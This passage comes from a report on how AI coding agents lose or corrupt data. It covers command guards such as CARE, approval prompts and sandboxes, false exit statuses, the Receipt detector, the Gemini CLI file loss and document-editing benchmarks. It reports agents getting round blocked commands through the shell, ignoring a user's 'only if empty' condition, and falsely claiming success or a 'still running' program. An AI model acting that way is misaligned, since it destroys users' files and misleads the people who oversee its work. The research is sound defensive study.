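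S = w₁·s(operation) + w₂·s(path) + w₃·s(pattern) + w₄·s(structure), where the weights add up to 1

CARE allows the command if the score S is below a lower threshold and blocks it if S reaches an upper threshold. If S is in between, CARE blocks the command when one piece of evidence is strong enough by itself, such as an attempt to write to a protected path. Otherwise a language model decides, and refuses if it is unsure.

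The main test had 549 commands, 220 dangerous and 329 safe. Only 23 went to the language model, so the average delay was 2.32 milliseconds. CARE caught 167 of the dangerous commands (75.91%) and blocked three of the safe ones (0.91%). With the rules alone, it caught the same 167 but blocked six safe commands. Adding the model therefore only allowed three more harmless file transfers, too few to establish a real difference.

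| Method | Dangerous commands caught | Safe commands blocked | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple text patterns | 17.27% | 0% | 0.01 ms |
| Language model judging every command | 67.27% | 11.25% | 45.90 ms |
| Granite Guardian, a safety model from IBM | 82.27% | 45.90% | 17.25 ms |
| CARE, rules only | 75.91% | 1.82% | 0.34 ms |
| CARE | 75.91% | 0.91% | 2.32 ms |

CARE also interfered very little with ordinary work. In a test of 300 everyday tasks with up to five turns each, agents solved 65.33% with CARE, the same share as with no guard. With Granite Guardian, which blocked 529 commands, they solved 49.33%.

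Without the path score, the rules caught only 52.73% of the dangerous commands. Writing to a system file, for instance, may be harmful even though reading one usually isn't. CARE also replaces a tilde with the home directory and follows symbolic links before it scores a path, so in principle it can recognise that `rm -rf ~` targets the home directory.

The detection rate is a poor estimate of how many agent mistakes CARE would catch, because most of the dangerous commands came from collections of attacks. These attacks include opening a connection for an intruder and deleting logs to hide traces. A mistaken command, such as one that deletes the wrong month's file, may look entirely routine. CARE also only checks Linux shell commands, so it would not have applied to the junction deletion. Of 600 attacks written by a language model, 37.33% got past CARE's rules-only version and worked when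 the researchers ran them in an isolated system.

### Dry runs and lists of matching files

A dry run shows what a command would do without doing it. Some programs have an option for this: `rsync --dry-run` lists the files that it would copy or delete, and `git clean -n` lists the untracked files that it would remove from a project. Many PowerShell commands on Windows accept `-WhatIf`. The standard `rm` and `mv` have no such option, but putting `echo` in front of a simple command makes the shell print it after filling in tildes and file patterns. For example, `echo rm -rf ~` prints `rm -rf /Users/anna`, which shows the user or the agent that the command would delete Anna's home directory rather than a stray file.

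The agent can also list the matching files first. Before it deletes all backup files in a folder, it can run

`find . -name '*.bak' -print`

and then replace `-print` with `-delete`. The order is important, because `find` works through its instructions from left to right. An agent that writes `find . -delete -name '*.bak'` deletes everything in the folder before the name comes into play. It is safer to save the list to a file and delete exactly what is on it, so that the second command doesn't have to select the files again. This also protects a file that arrives between the check and the deletion.

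A list helps only if it contains the information that would reveal the mistake. If the agent puts `echo` in front of `mv` in the loop that overwrites eleven monthly files, the loop instead prints twelve lines, from `mv 2025-01.csv archive` to `mv 2025-12.csv archive`. Every line looks right, and none shows that the folder `archive` does not exist. The agent would have to check that separately, for example with `test -d archive`.

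The junction deletion would also have been hard to spot on a list because the script reached the live files through the mirror, so all 55,550 paths would have begun with the mirror's address. A high count would not have looked suspicious either, since a mirror is supposed to contain a copy of the whole project. The agent would have needed to convert each path to its real location, for example with Python's `os.path.realpath`, to see the 48,218 live files listed under the project's address.

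An agent that writes its own deletion script can include a dry-run mode that prints paths instead of deleting them. The dry run must select files with the same code as the real run, or the preview may differ from the result. If someone else wrote the script, running it on a copy of the files may be the only safe way to preview it.

### Filters and approval prompts

The text filters in most harnesses consist of rules that allow a command, block it or require the user's approval. Zhong and colleagues counted about 150 default rules in Claude Code, 122 in Copilot, 120 in Codex, 75 in Gemini CLI and 10 in OpenCode. Cursor has none by default, though users can add their own.

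The text of a command doesn't determine its effect on files, and longer rule lists don't solve this problem. Different commands can delete the same file, so a rule against one of them leaves the others available. The same command can be harmless or destructive depending on its options, the current folder and the contents of any script it starts. An agent can get around a rule without intending to, because it will normally try another way to finish the task if a harness blocks its first attempt. Filters that didn't account for a command's effect contributed to 52 of the 290 reports. In 77 reports, the agent used the shell for something that the rules for built-in tools would have stopped.

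A sandbox limits what a command can do, however the command is written, but it can't distinguish a correct deletion from a mistaken one among the files the agent needs for its task. It also blocks legitimate work such as running tests, and the harness then offers to run the command again without the sandbox. After enough of these offers, some users turn the sandbox off. Poorly fitting sandboxes contributed to 41 reports. Antipov notes that Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't work on Windows without WSL2, a way of running Linux inside Windows, so developers there may have no sandbox.

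An approval prompt leaves the decision to the user, who usually sees the same text as the filter. That text can contain too little information or too much. Approving `python3 setup.py` looks routine but authorises whatever the script contains. One Codex user reported that the prompt showed only the first of several commands on a line. By contrast, when asked to replace one word in a file, Codex wrote a multi-line command with error handling and a check of the result. Its longest command in the researchers' tests had 330 characters.

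Users can also face hundreds of approval prompts in one session, which Zhong and colleagues link to decision fatigue. One user approved repeated deletions of configuration files without reading any of the prompts. Others turn prompts off, and automatic approval contributed to 80 reports, while uninformative prompts contributed to 31.

The "don't ask again" option reduces prompts but can grant more than the user intended. For the one-word replacement, Codex offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place. Accepting would have let it edit any file it could reach. Likewise, a user who gives `rm` general approval so that the agent can delete a project's temporary folders has also approved the `rm` command with the home directory at the end. When fegome90-cmd reported the Cursor loss, the forum reply recommended running the agent in an isolated environment, switching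 off automatic runs or listing the permitted commands.

### Laboratory tests with hidden deletions

Zhong and colleagues also tested what agents do when a routine command has a destructive side effect. They prepared 11 projects of 10 to 41 lines of code and gave the agents ordinary requests, such as to run a formatter, build a package or clean up temporary files. Each command also did something the request did not call for. For example, the clean-up script deleted the project's README file along with the temporary ones, and a program meant to check code for errors deleted source files.

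Claude Code and Copilot, both using Sonnet 4.6, each let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. Gemini CLI did so in nine and failed to run the command in the other two. Codex asked the user for permission in all 11, but only because its sandbox had blocked the command. It asked whether to run the command outside the sandbox and did not mention the files that would disappear, so the researchers did not count these cases as successes.

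In three of the tasks, the whole command was a single script that the agent could have read in seconds. Claude Code, Copilot and Gemini CLI failed all three. In two other tasks, an agent looked inside the command and caught the problem. Copilot read the packaging scripts in one, found the deletion and asked the user. In the other, Claude Code reconstructed readable code from a compiled program and also asked the user.

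These tests were traps, and few real formatters delete documentation, so the failure rates are a poor guide to how often agents fail in ordinary work. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones may inspect scripts more often. The results do show that an agent may run a script without ever reading it if the script's name fits the task. A user can reduce this risk by asking the agent to read any unfamiliar script first and list the files the script writes or deletes. Staging holds changes back until the user accepts them, so nobody has to predict what the script will do.

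### The same command, right or wrong

One of the 290 reports shows why better risk scores would not be enough. A user asked Claude Code to remove a folder only if it was empty. The folder contained files that existed nowhere else, and the agent deleted it with `rm -rf`. The same command would have been correct if the user had asked to delete the folder and its contents. Althoubi's verifier would accept the command in both cases because it is valid. CARE might allow or block it, but its decision would be the same either way because it checks the command and path without the user's request.

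So neither check can confirm that a command does what the user meant. The agent could have enforced the user's condition by using `rmdir`, which removes a folder only if it is empty and otherwise returns an error. The mistaken command would then have failed without deleting any files. But the agent needed to understand the request to choose `rmdir` over `rm -rf`, and it had not understood it.

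## Why can a command report success without doing the job?

Even a well-chosen command may not do its job. Programs such as `mv` and `rm` normally print nothing when they succeed, so the agent often has only the exit status to judge by. A status of 0 means the program ended without encountering anything its author chose to treat as an error. Suppose an agent means to delete `2025-01.csv` but types `rm -f 2025-1.csv`. No file has that name, and the `-f` option makes `rm` ignore missing files, so the command deletes nothing and returns 0.

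When a line contains several commands, the shell returns a single exit status, usually that of the last command. An earlier command can therefore fail without affecting the status.

### Prompts that nobody answers

Some programs ask a question before they act, as `rm -i` does. If the harness has closed the program's input, the program gets no answer and often uses a default. If the input is an open pipe or a terminal where nobody is typing, the program usually waits.

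Yang and colleagues built a catalogue called Litmus to measure these outcomes. It has 158 command lines for 77 programs. Each command either prompts for a response, such as a confirmation, a password or a menu choice, or opens a text editor. The researchers ran each command three times per type of input without replying, then checked whether the requested action had happened. The totals differ mainly because the 33 Windows commands had no terminal test.

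| Outcome without a reply | Closed input | Open pipe | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned 0 without the requested action | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Acted without the usual confirmation | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Finished normally | 31 | 13 | 2 |
| Failed with a non-zero status | 81 | 35 | 0 |
| Hung until stopped | 14 | 101 | 123 |
| Total | 156 | 157 | 125 |

With closed input, about half the commands failed visibly, but 18 of the 156 (11.5%) reported success without doing the job. For example, `docker system prune`, which clears out unused data, removed nothing, and `find -ok` and `tar -w`, which ask about each file, skipped every one. Another 12 commands posed a different risk because they acted without confirmation. One of these, `ssh-keygen`, which creates a key for logging in to other computers, made one with an empty passphrase.

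Status 0 was especially poor evidence that the job was done when a command asks for confirmation. Of the 47 such commands in the closed-input test, 16 ended without an error or a hang. Ten of those 16 had done nothing, five had acted without the confirmation, and only one had finished normally. The researchers chose these commands because they ask for confirmation, so the rates don't apply to ordinary commands, most of which never do.

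Agents often run commands with the input closed. When no terminal is attached, as in a scheduled job, seven of the eight harnesses tested (all but Terminus 2) close the input of a plain command. Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode also close it when the user has a terminal open. However, Claude Code gives an open pipe to commands that contain a here-document, a block of text written into the command itself. The same prompt for input from a command can therefore lead to a skipped action in one call and a hang in the next.

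It is hard to predict from a command's text whether the command will wait for input. The best predictor the researchers trained reached an average precision of only 0.477 for waits on a pipe, where 1 would be perfect.

In public records of agent runs, commands rarely stop to wait for input. The researchers found 1,345 such waits in three collections, two of which together contain about 2.4 million shell calls. A prompt from the tool Corepack, asking permission to download a package manager, accounted for 339 of them. This count is little help in estimating how often commands falsely report success, because a command that skips its action returns at once and so isn't counted as a wait. When the researchers replayed 123 of the waits, 70 occurred again. Closing the input ended all 70, and 41 of those commands returned 0, the code for success, though 12 of the 41 had not done their work.

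### Pipelines and loops

Six of the 41 printed a failure that a pipeline kept out of the exit status. A pipeline, written with the character `|`, passes the output of one program to the next, and by default the shell returns only the status of the last program. Take a script that merges the twelve monthly files and prints the number of rows it has read from each:

`python merge.py 2>&1 | grep rows`

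`2>&1` sends error messages down the same pipe as the normal output, and `grep` keeps only the lines that contain "rows". If the script crashes on the March file, `grep` still finds the lines for January and February and returns 0. The error message probably doesn't contain the word "rows", so `grep` drops it. To catch the failure, the agent would have to notice that ten months are missing from the output.

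In Bash, the setting `set -o pipefail` makes a pipeline return a failure if any program in it fails. Not every shell accepts it. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the shell `dash` stopped five of Terminal-Bench's reference solutions at that line. The setting can also report a failure when nothing has gone wrong. In `sort big.csv | head -n 5`, `head` closes the pipe once it has five lines. The operating system may then stop `sort` with a signal, and the pipeline returns the failure code 141 although its output is correct.

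Loops hide failures in a similar way:

`for f in 2025-*.csv; do python convert.py "$f"; done`

A shell loop returns the exit status of the last command it ran. If a loop converts monthly files from January to December, and March fails but December succeeds, the loop returns 0, which means success. `find` with `-exec … \;` can return 0 even if every conversion fails. With `+` instead of `\;`, `find` returns a failure status if any of its calls fails, but the conversion script must then accept several files at once.

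A loop can also miss a file altogether. Bash distinguishes capital letters by default, so the pattern above doesn't match `2025-03.CSV`. No command runs on that file, so none can fail. Python scripts often skip files deliberately. A script that catches every error and moves on to the next file will exit with 0 unless its author added code to return a different status. An agent can make the status more useful by having the script count the files it expected and the files it finished, and return a non-zero status if the numbers differ.

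### Background processes

If a command ends in `&`, the shell starts it in the background and immediately returns 0, so the status doesn't show whether the work will finish. Yang and colleagues tested what happens later with a program that logs when it starts, a message every two seconds while it runs, any signal it receives, and when it ends normally.

In Claude Code, an agent can hand part of a job to a sub-agent, a second agent with its own conversation. When the main agent started a 150-second test program in Claude Code's background mode, the program finished and the agent received a notice. When a sub-agent did the same, Claude Code stopped the program as soon as the sub-agent returned, two to six seconds into the run, and sent no notice. Programs that the sub-agent started with `&` or `nohup` ran to the end.

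In a Windows test without an interactive screen, Codex CLI stopped a foreground program 10 to 14 seconds into a 100-second run, but the agent said that the program was "still running". If the program had been converting a folder of photos, the user would have been left with only some of them converted. The test covered one version of each harness, so an update could change this behaviour.

### Commands that change before they run

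A command can also change on its way from the agent to the program. Yang, Li and colleagues examined 47,828 shell calls that Claude Code and Codex made on the Windows computers of six developers. They compared the text the agent sent with the text the shell or program received, without rerunning the commands.

Claude Code's Bash tool changed the command text in 12.0% of the 7,491 calls most at risk, those with at least 1,000 characters, a here-document or a double backslash. Usually, it turned two backslashes into one. If `"\\n"` in a Python script becomes `"\n"`, the script still runs but writes a line break instead of a backslash followed by the letter n. Of the 663 such calls that ran before the researchers installed a repair, 535 (80.7%) did the wrong thing without reporting an error. The tool also cut some very long commands short, but all 11 of those that ran failed visibly.

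Qwen Code, another harness, passes commands on Windows to `cmd.exe`, which stops reading at the first line break. As a result, 30 of its 31 multi-line commands ran as an empty program. This is mainly a Windows problem. On Linux, Claude Code and Codex delivered every tested command as written.

In one laboratory task, 13 models had to save work in Git with a message that contained quotation marks. All 13 wrote a correct command, but the method used to launch it removed or split parts of it. Only one of the 39 runs saved the intended message, and in 19 runs the agent claimed success anyway. An agent should be able to avoid most such changes by saving a long script to a file with the harness's built-in writing tool and then running the file.

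### Receipt: showing the agent that a program is waiting

Yang and colleagues designed a remedy for unanswered prompts, called Receipt. It keeps a program's input open and sends no reply, so the program waits instead of taking a default. Ten times a second, Receipt reads from the operating system what each thread of the command is doing. (A thread is a strand of work within a program.) A thread t may be waiting for the user if

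s(t) ∈ S, D(t) ∩ C ≠ ∅ and D(t) ∩ F = ∅

Here s(t) is the thread's current request to the operating system, S is the set of requests that read or wait for input, and D(t) is the set of sources the thread is waiting on. At least one of these sources must be in C, the inputs that Receipt controls. None can be in F, the sources that someone else could supply, such as a network connection. So a program waiting for a download doesn't count as waiting for an answer.

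If the condition holds for one second, with no new output and almost no processor use, Receipt treats it as a real wait. It normally stops the program and sends the agent a message with the program's name and its last line of output, which is usually the question. The message also includes a warning that anything the program did earlier is unverified. The agent then decides whether to answer, choose a different option or give up.

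Receipt recognised 102 of 120 commands that prompt for input at a terminal and raised no false alarms on 119 other commands. Most of the 18 it missed did not wait for input when Receipt ran them. A simpler rule that stops any program after one second without output ended 82 of the 119 other commands, many while they were still working.

The researchers wrote 25 pairs of tasks, called Tripwire, to test whether this helps agents. The tasks in a pair share the same instructions and hidden check of the end state, but differ in one detail that determines whether a program prompts for input. In one pair, the agent has to delete temporary files but keep three CSV files. The control version uses `find -exec`, which deletes without asking, and the trap version uses `find -ok`, which asks before deleting each file. Any difference in success within a pair comes from the prompt, apart from chance variation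 between runs.

Five models each ran the trap versions of 15 pairs three times in mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness, so each row of the table covers 225 runs.

| How the harness handles input | Verified successes | False successes | Median time | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed input | 153 | 34 | 53 s | 4.4 million |
| Plain terminal | 158 | 28 | 105 s | 10.4 million |
| Receipt's detector, one-line notice | 162 | 20 | 66 s | 7.8 million |
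| Receipt, full message | 176 | 9 | 62 s | 7.9 million |

Receipt raised the success rate from 68% with closed input to 78%, and cut false successes from 15% of runs to 4%. The 95% interval for the drop in false successes is wide, from about 3 to 21 percentage points, because there were only 15 tasks. Receipt also used 1.8 times as many tokens as closed input. The full message reduced false successes by 4.9 points more than the one-line notice did, but the interval for that difference starts at 0.4 points, so the benefit of the wording is less certain.

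The researchers compared Receipt with other remedies on one of the five models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which made 45 trap runs. With closed input, the model had 33 successes and six false successes. Adding an instruction to verify the goal before finishing changed this only to 35 successes and five false successes. An outcome monitor, which compares each result with rules learned from earlier runs, did no better than closed input, with 30 and six. With a process inspector from the Chinese AI lab DeepSeek, the figures were 35 and three. The inspector checks only a program's standard input, so it misses password prompts that read straight from the terminal.

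A plain terminal did almost as well as Receipt on this model. Both had 40 successes, and the plain terminal had two false successes to Receipt's one. Receipt's main advantage there was speed, with a median of 51 seconds per trap run against 111 for the plain terminal. The researchers also trained a classifier to spot false successes from the text of finished runs. Across all five models, when allowed to flag a tenth of the runs, it caught only six of the 34 false successes under closed input.

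The five models, four from the Qwen2.5 family and Llama 3.1 70B, are open-weight models from 2024. Current agents probably check their results more often and would recover from more of the skipped actions, so the drop from 34 false successes to nine may overstate how much Receipt would help today. The false returns don't depend on the model, because they come from how a program handles closed input.

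The same team wrote the tasks and the detector, which could have favoured Receipt. To guard against this, they finalised the detector before writing the last ten pairs of tasks. With Receipt, the agent completed all ten trap tasks from those pairs in Terminus 2, again using Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Over all 25 pairs, the agent completed 17 trap tasks without Receipt and 25 with it.

Terminus 2 types the agent's commands into a terminal that stays open, so a program waiting for input can take the next command as its answer. In one task, the agent had queued a `cd` command when a database script stopped to ask a question. The script took `cd` as the answer and rebuilt the database. In the same task, Receipt held the command back and showed the question to the agent, which answered no.

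Receipt detects only programs that wait for input. It would not help with the merge script that crashed in a pipeline, the skipped March file or the missing backslash.

### The Gemini CLI loss of July 2025

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* dates the best-known case of an agent carrying on as if a failed command had worked to 21 July 2025. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager trying out Google's Gemini CLI on Windows, asked it to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents to a new folder. Gupta is not a developer, according to Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*.

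WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) describes how the agent ran `mkdir` to create the destination folder. The command failed, but the agent took it as a success and began moving files. According to Gupta's analysis, the Windows command `move` renames a file if the destination folder does not exist, so each file overwrote the one before it and only the last was left, as in the `mv` loop with the twelve monthly files.

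Part of that explanation is doubtful. Gupta said that the technical analysis was written with the help of AI and invited corrections. Readers on Hacker News supplied several, which frontpage reproduces. The agent had run `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`, a single command to move all the files. One reader pointed out that Windows doesn't allow this if the destination is not a folder, because it can't move several files to a single file name. The MS-DOS help page *MOVE* describes the same restriction. According to Microsoft's reference for `move`, the command also prompts before overwriting a file by default, except in batch scripts. Another reader noted that the one file that should have survived didn't appear in the later listings.

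Moving the files one at a time could have destroyed them in the way Gupta described, but the published accounts don't show whether that happened. They also don't show whether `mkdir` returned 0 or the agent overlooked an error. The agent later wrote that the command had "likely failed silently", but that was a guess.

A bug report on Cursor's forum, *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*, describes an agent that lost the files to a renaming script. The title suggests that the script was written for bash but ran in `zsh`, the standard shell on a Mac. Bash stores the text that a search pattern has matched in a variable that `zsh` doesn't fill by default. A script that builds new names from that variable can give many files the same name, and `mv` then overwrites each file with the next without reporting an error.

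In the Gemini case, one command between `mkdir` and the first `move` would have exposed the problem:

`dir "..\anuraag_xyz project"`

If the folder does not exist, listing it in Windows returns "File Not Found", and the agent can stop before moving any files. The check has to come before the first move, because that move could rename a file to the folder's name, and a later listing would show that file. Gemini CLI also reported to Gupta that its security settings prevented it from searching outside the project folder, so it might have been unable to list the destination. That would have been a good reason not to move any files there.

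## How is data damaged when an agent edits or rewrites a file?

An agent can also damage a file's contents while leaving the file in place. Suppose a user asks an agent to correct one customer's phone number in `customers.csv`, which has 1,000 rows. The agent can rewrite the file by having the model produce all 1,000 rows again with the right number in place. It can make a local edit by sending the harness only the old line and the new one. Or it can run a script that loads the file, changes the number and saves the result.

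When the model rewrites the file, it may alter any of the 999 rows that should stay the same. A local edit leaves those rows alone unless it is made in the wrong place. A script copies the rows without passing them through the model, but if it misreads a column, the same mistake affects every row.

### Rewriting a whole document

In April 2026, researchers at Microsoft published DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that measures how much of a document survives a long series of edits. It covers 52 kinds of documents, including Python code, recipes, music notation and crystallography data. Each document is 3,000 to 5,000 tokens long, or several pages. The model also receives 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of other documents that it doesn't need.

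The researchers didn't have to write a correct answer for each edit, because every edit in the benchmark can be reversed. A model might split a list of expenses into one file per category, for example, and later merge those files back into the original list. If s is the original document, E the edit, E⁻¹ its reversal and M(d, E) the model's result when it applies E to a document d, then the model ends up with

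ŝ = M(M(s, E), E⁻¹)

and a perfect model would return ŝ = s. The score is the similarity of s and ŝ, from 0% to 100%. For each kind of document, a separate program compares the content, such as the ingredients and amounts in a recipe, so a change in spacing costs nothing. If an edit would lose information, such as the order of the sections, the instruction tells the model to record it in a second file.

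A full test has ten of these pairs, or 20 interactions, each a new conversation that starts from the previous result. The three best of the 19 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, lost about 25% of the content on average. 17 of the 19 models kept Python files nearly intact. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* reports an average loss of under 1% for Python, compared with 19–34% for strong models across the whole benchmark.

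Few users edit a document 20 times without looking at it, so the first pair of edits is a better guide to everyday work. GPT 5.4 kept 94.3% of the content after that pair. If the edit and its reversal did equal damage, each damaged about 3% of the content. But results varied widely between runs. In 14% of GPT 5.4's runs, the share of content kept fell by at least ten points in the first pair, and by the end 55% of its runs had at least one such drop. These large drops account for about 80% of all the damage. A user will therefore usually get back a nearly perfect document, but occasionally a badly damaged one.

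Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest ones mostly altered it. Alterations are harder to notice than deletions. An expense list that has lost ten rows is visibly shorter, but one with a wrong amount looks the same as before.

Longer documents lost more of their content. After 20 interactions, GPT 5.4 kept 91.4% of the content in documents of about 1,000 tokens, but 59.9% in documents of about 10,000 tokens. Removing the documents the task didn't need raised its final score from 71.5% to 77.8%, which is a reason to start an agent in a folder that contains only the files for the task.

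The scores may be slightly too high, because a half-finished edit is usually easier to reverse than a complete one. A model that returned the document unchanged would score 100%, so the researchers had GPT 5.4 judge whether models had attempted the edits. It judged that they had at least partly completed 93.8% of the steps in a sample, but had only partly completed 16.7%.

### The dispute over tools

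The researchers also gave four models a simple harness with tools to read files, write files and run Python, and all four did worse with it.

| Model | No tools, after 2 interactions | Tools, after 2 | No tools, after 20 | Tools, after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 89.2% | 71.5% | 68.3% |
| GPT 5.2 | 92.7% | 90.7% | 66.1% | 63.4% |
| GPT 5.1 | 90.8% | 83.2% | 60.5% | 52.1% |
| GPT 4.1 | 88.9% | 84.4% | 49.5% | 40.4% |

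Simon Willison objected to this part of the study in a May 2026 Hacker News thread, *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*. A model that reads a file with one tool and writes it back with another is still rewriting the whole file. The harness lacked tools for replacing a passage or inserting a line, which Willison considers essential for avoiding risky rewrites. He acknowledged that the models could have made such replacements in Python, but suspected that a better harness would raise the scores.

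The lack of a replacement tool is probably only part of the explanation, although the harness was basic and Microsoft warns against treating it as representative of commercial systems. GPT 5.4 relied on code alone in just under half of the cases and still did slightly worse than without tools. The choice of tasks probably mattered too, because the researchers left out edits that a short program could solve. To split a document by topic or reclassify its entries, a model has to read the content and may need to make changes on every page. A tool that replaces one passage at a time would help less with those tasks than with changing a phone number.

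So the 25% loss has little bearing on asking Claude Code to correct one line. It is more relevant when a user asks an agent to reorganise a long report and the agent rewrites all of it.

Results from fuller harnesses support Willison's general point that the harness matters. *DocOps* (2026) tested models on document tasks in four harnesses, including Codex, Claude Code and one that offered special document tools but no shell. Depending on the set-up, GPT-5.5 passed 13.8% to 67.1% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 11.9% to 55.2%. These pass rates can't be compared directly with the DELEGATE-52 results, which measure the share of content that survives.

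Models are also improving quickly. GPT-4o scored 14.7% on DELEGATE-52, and GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5%. Agents with current models probably lose less data, though an occasional loss could still be severe even if the average is low.

Even a model that copies perfectly can destroy data by rewriting a file if someone else has changed the file since the model read it. *RevGuard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to change the title of a scientific paper. While it works, a co-author revises a section in the same file. The agent then writes back the full text it read earlier, with the new title, which erases the co-author's revision. The document still compiles and has the right title, so nothing draws attention to the loss.

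### Local edits and the text they quote

A local edit must identify the passage to change, either by position, such as "line 3", or by quoting the existing text. The choice matters if the file has changed since the agent read it. Suppose an agent reads a price list and decides to raise the price of the notebook from 3.50 to 3.80. Before the agent acts, a colleague adds an eraser at the top of the list.

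| Line | When the agent reads the file | After the colleague's change | After the agent replaces line 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `item,price` | `item,price` | `item,price` |
| 2 | `pencil,1.20` | `eraser,0.90` | `eraser,0.90` |
| 3 | `notebook,3.50` | `pencil,1.20` | `notebook,3.80` |
| 4 | `folder,2.10` | `notebook,3.50` | `notebook,3.50` |
| 5 | | `folder,2.10` | `folder,2.10` |

The pencil is now missing from the file, and the notebook has two prices. The harness accepted the edit because line 3 exists and any text can replace it. The file still has the correct number of lines, so a line count would not reveal the error.

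If the agent instead asks the harness to replace `notebook,3.50` with `notebook,3.80`, the harness finds the old text on line 4 and changes the right row. If the colleague had changed the notebook's price instead, the harness would find no match and return an error, and the agent could read the file again. Quoting the old text lets the harness check that it is still in the file before writing anything, which a line number alone does not allow.

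An agent can also cause this problem by itself. If it inserts a line near the top of a file and keeps using the line numbers from its first reading, every edit further down will be off by one line. It can avoid this by editing from the bottom of the file upwards.

Althoubi measured this difference with 640 edits to 224 Python files. Althoubi wrote each edit in several formats, then shifted the file's lines or changed its indentation before applying the edit. One format, the unified diff, lists the lines to remove and add, along with some unchanged lines around them.

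| How the edit finds its place | Correct after the file changed | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|
| Exact quoted text | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quoted text, ignoring differences in spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Quoted text, approximate match | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Unified diff | 37.5–53.6% | 0% |
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |

When lines had shifted by just one, edits by line number silently corrupted 99.1% of the files. Edits by exact quotation or unified diff often failed, but always without corrupting the file. Exact quotation probably failed mainly because of changes in indentation, since a line shift alone leaves the quoted text intact.

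Identifying the function to replace by name was also unsafe. These edits replaced the wrong function 12.7% of the time even when the file hadn't changed, because some files contained several functions with the same name.

Making an agent quote the text it wants to replace protects the file only if the harness rejects any quote that doesn't exactly match one passage. When Althoubi let the harness take the first of several matches, exact quotation silently failed in 2.0% of cases. With approximate matching, silent failures rose from 2.3% to 39.3% when edits changed several passages at once, because each passage then had less text to identify it.

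Althoubi therefore wrote a stricter program called Robust-Apply. It first looks for a single exact match, or a single match that differs only in spacing. If it finds neither, it accepts an approximate match only if the similarity is at least 0.90 and at least 0.20 higher than the next-best candidate's. Robust-Apply made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but it completed only 51% of the single edits to changed files, compared with 98% for the loosest matching. Because an agent can retry a refused edit, it is usually better to accept more refusals in return for fewer silent errors.

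Althoubi made the shifts deliberately, so the 99.1% does not measure how often agents corrupt files. An edit by line number is harmless if the file has not changed since the agent read it. The study also covered only Python files. In a CSV file, identical rows are common, so a quoted row may match several places, and the agent then has to quote neighbouring rows too.

Edits that fail without damaging the file are still a problem. *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (_can1357, 2026) compared edit formats on small bugs planted in the code of React, a library for building web pages. With the patch format that Codex uses, 50.7% of Grok 4's edits and 46.2% of GLM-4.7's edits failed. Claude Code's Edit tool also fails often, because the text to be replaced must match the file exactly.

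_can1357 built an alternative in which the harness labels each line with its number and a short code computed from its text, such as `2:f1`. The model uses the label to identify the line to edit. If the line has since changed, the code no longer matches and the harness rejects the edit. Grok Code Fast 1 solved 6.7% of the tasks with patches and 68.3% with these labels. For most of the 16 models, the labels worked at least as well as quoting the old text.

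The protection isn't complete. A two-digit hexadecimal code has 256 possible values, so a different line will match by chance about one time in 256. Identical lines, such as blank ones, would also share a code if it depends only on their text.

### Edits that find the right place but change too much

Quoted text shows where an edit belongs but doesn't limit what the agent writes there or what else it changes. Chen and colleagues set such limits in a contract, which a program enforces before it saves an edit. The contract specifies which version of the files the agent read, which files it may change, how many lines it may change, and which passages must stay. For the new title, it allows at most two changed lines in `main.tex` and requires the author's name and two section labels to stay. A language model writes the contract from the user's request, and in one variant a second model reviews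 it.

The researchers planted faults in editing tasks on documents written in LaTeX, a text format for typesetting, and counted how many reached the saved files. Three small models attempted 30 tasks twice with each method.

| Method | Tasks completed | Planted faults saved |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the whole file | 8 of 179 | 0 |
| Exact patch | 46 of 180 | 132 |
| Patch tied to the content it replaces | 57 of 180 | 120 |
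| Contract from one model | 161 of 180 | 0 |
| Contract with a second model's review | 151 of 180 | 0 |

Git was not an adequate substitute for the contract. In a separate test, it merged the agent's changes with a collaborator's without a conflict in 176 of 180 runs, but it let through 123 planted faults. Git detects when two people change the same lines, but it has no information about which lines the user wanted changed.

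Because the researchers planted the faults, these counts don't show how often agents make such mistakes on their own. But users can easily apply the limit on changed lines themselves. If a user asks an agent to correct one phone number, a comparison of the old and new files should show one changed row, and 300 changed rows would be a reason for suspicion.

*PatchWrite* (2026) provides some evidence that readers prefer small local edits to larger rewrites. It compared scientific drafts repaired in each way. Both versions fixed the original fault, but readers chose the local edit in all 16 pairs where the facts had to stay the same.

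### Scripts that misread values

Scripts avoid copying errors, but a script can change a file even if all it does is load and save it. Many agents use pandas, a Python library for working with tables:

`df = pd.read_csv("customers.csv"); df.to_csv("customers.csv", index=False)`

By default, pandas infers each column's type from its values. If every value in the customer number column consists of digits, pandas reads the column as numbers and drops leading zeros. The script then writes the identifier `00217` back to the file as `217`, and the command exits with status 0, which indicates success.

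Other values can change in the same step:

- If one customer number is missing, pandas normally reads the column as decimals and writes `217.0`.
- A price of `12.50` becomes `12.5`.
- The text `NA`, which is the country code for Namibia, counts as a missing value and becomes an empty field.
- In a column of decimals, a 17-digit account number such as `12345678901234567` ends in 8 instead of 7, because this number format can't represent every whole number above about nine quadrillion.

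The agent can prevent all of these by reading every value as text, with the options `dtype=str` and `keep_default_na=False`. It can then convert only the columns it needs for calculations.

The damage is harder to repair later. If all customer numbers originally had five digits, a script can add the leading zeros back. But if `217` and `00217` belonged to different customers, both are now `217`, and only the original file can show which was which.

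### Joins that multiply rows

A join combines two tables by matching a shared column. Suppose a shop has one table of 1,000 orders, each with a customer number, and another of customers' names and addresses. The user asks the agent to add the customer's region to every order and calculate total sales.

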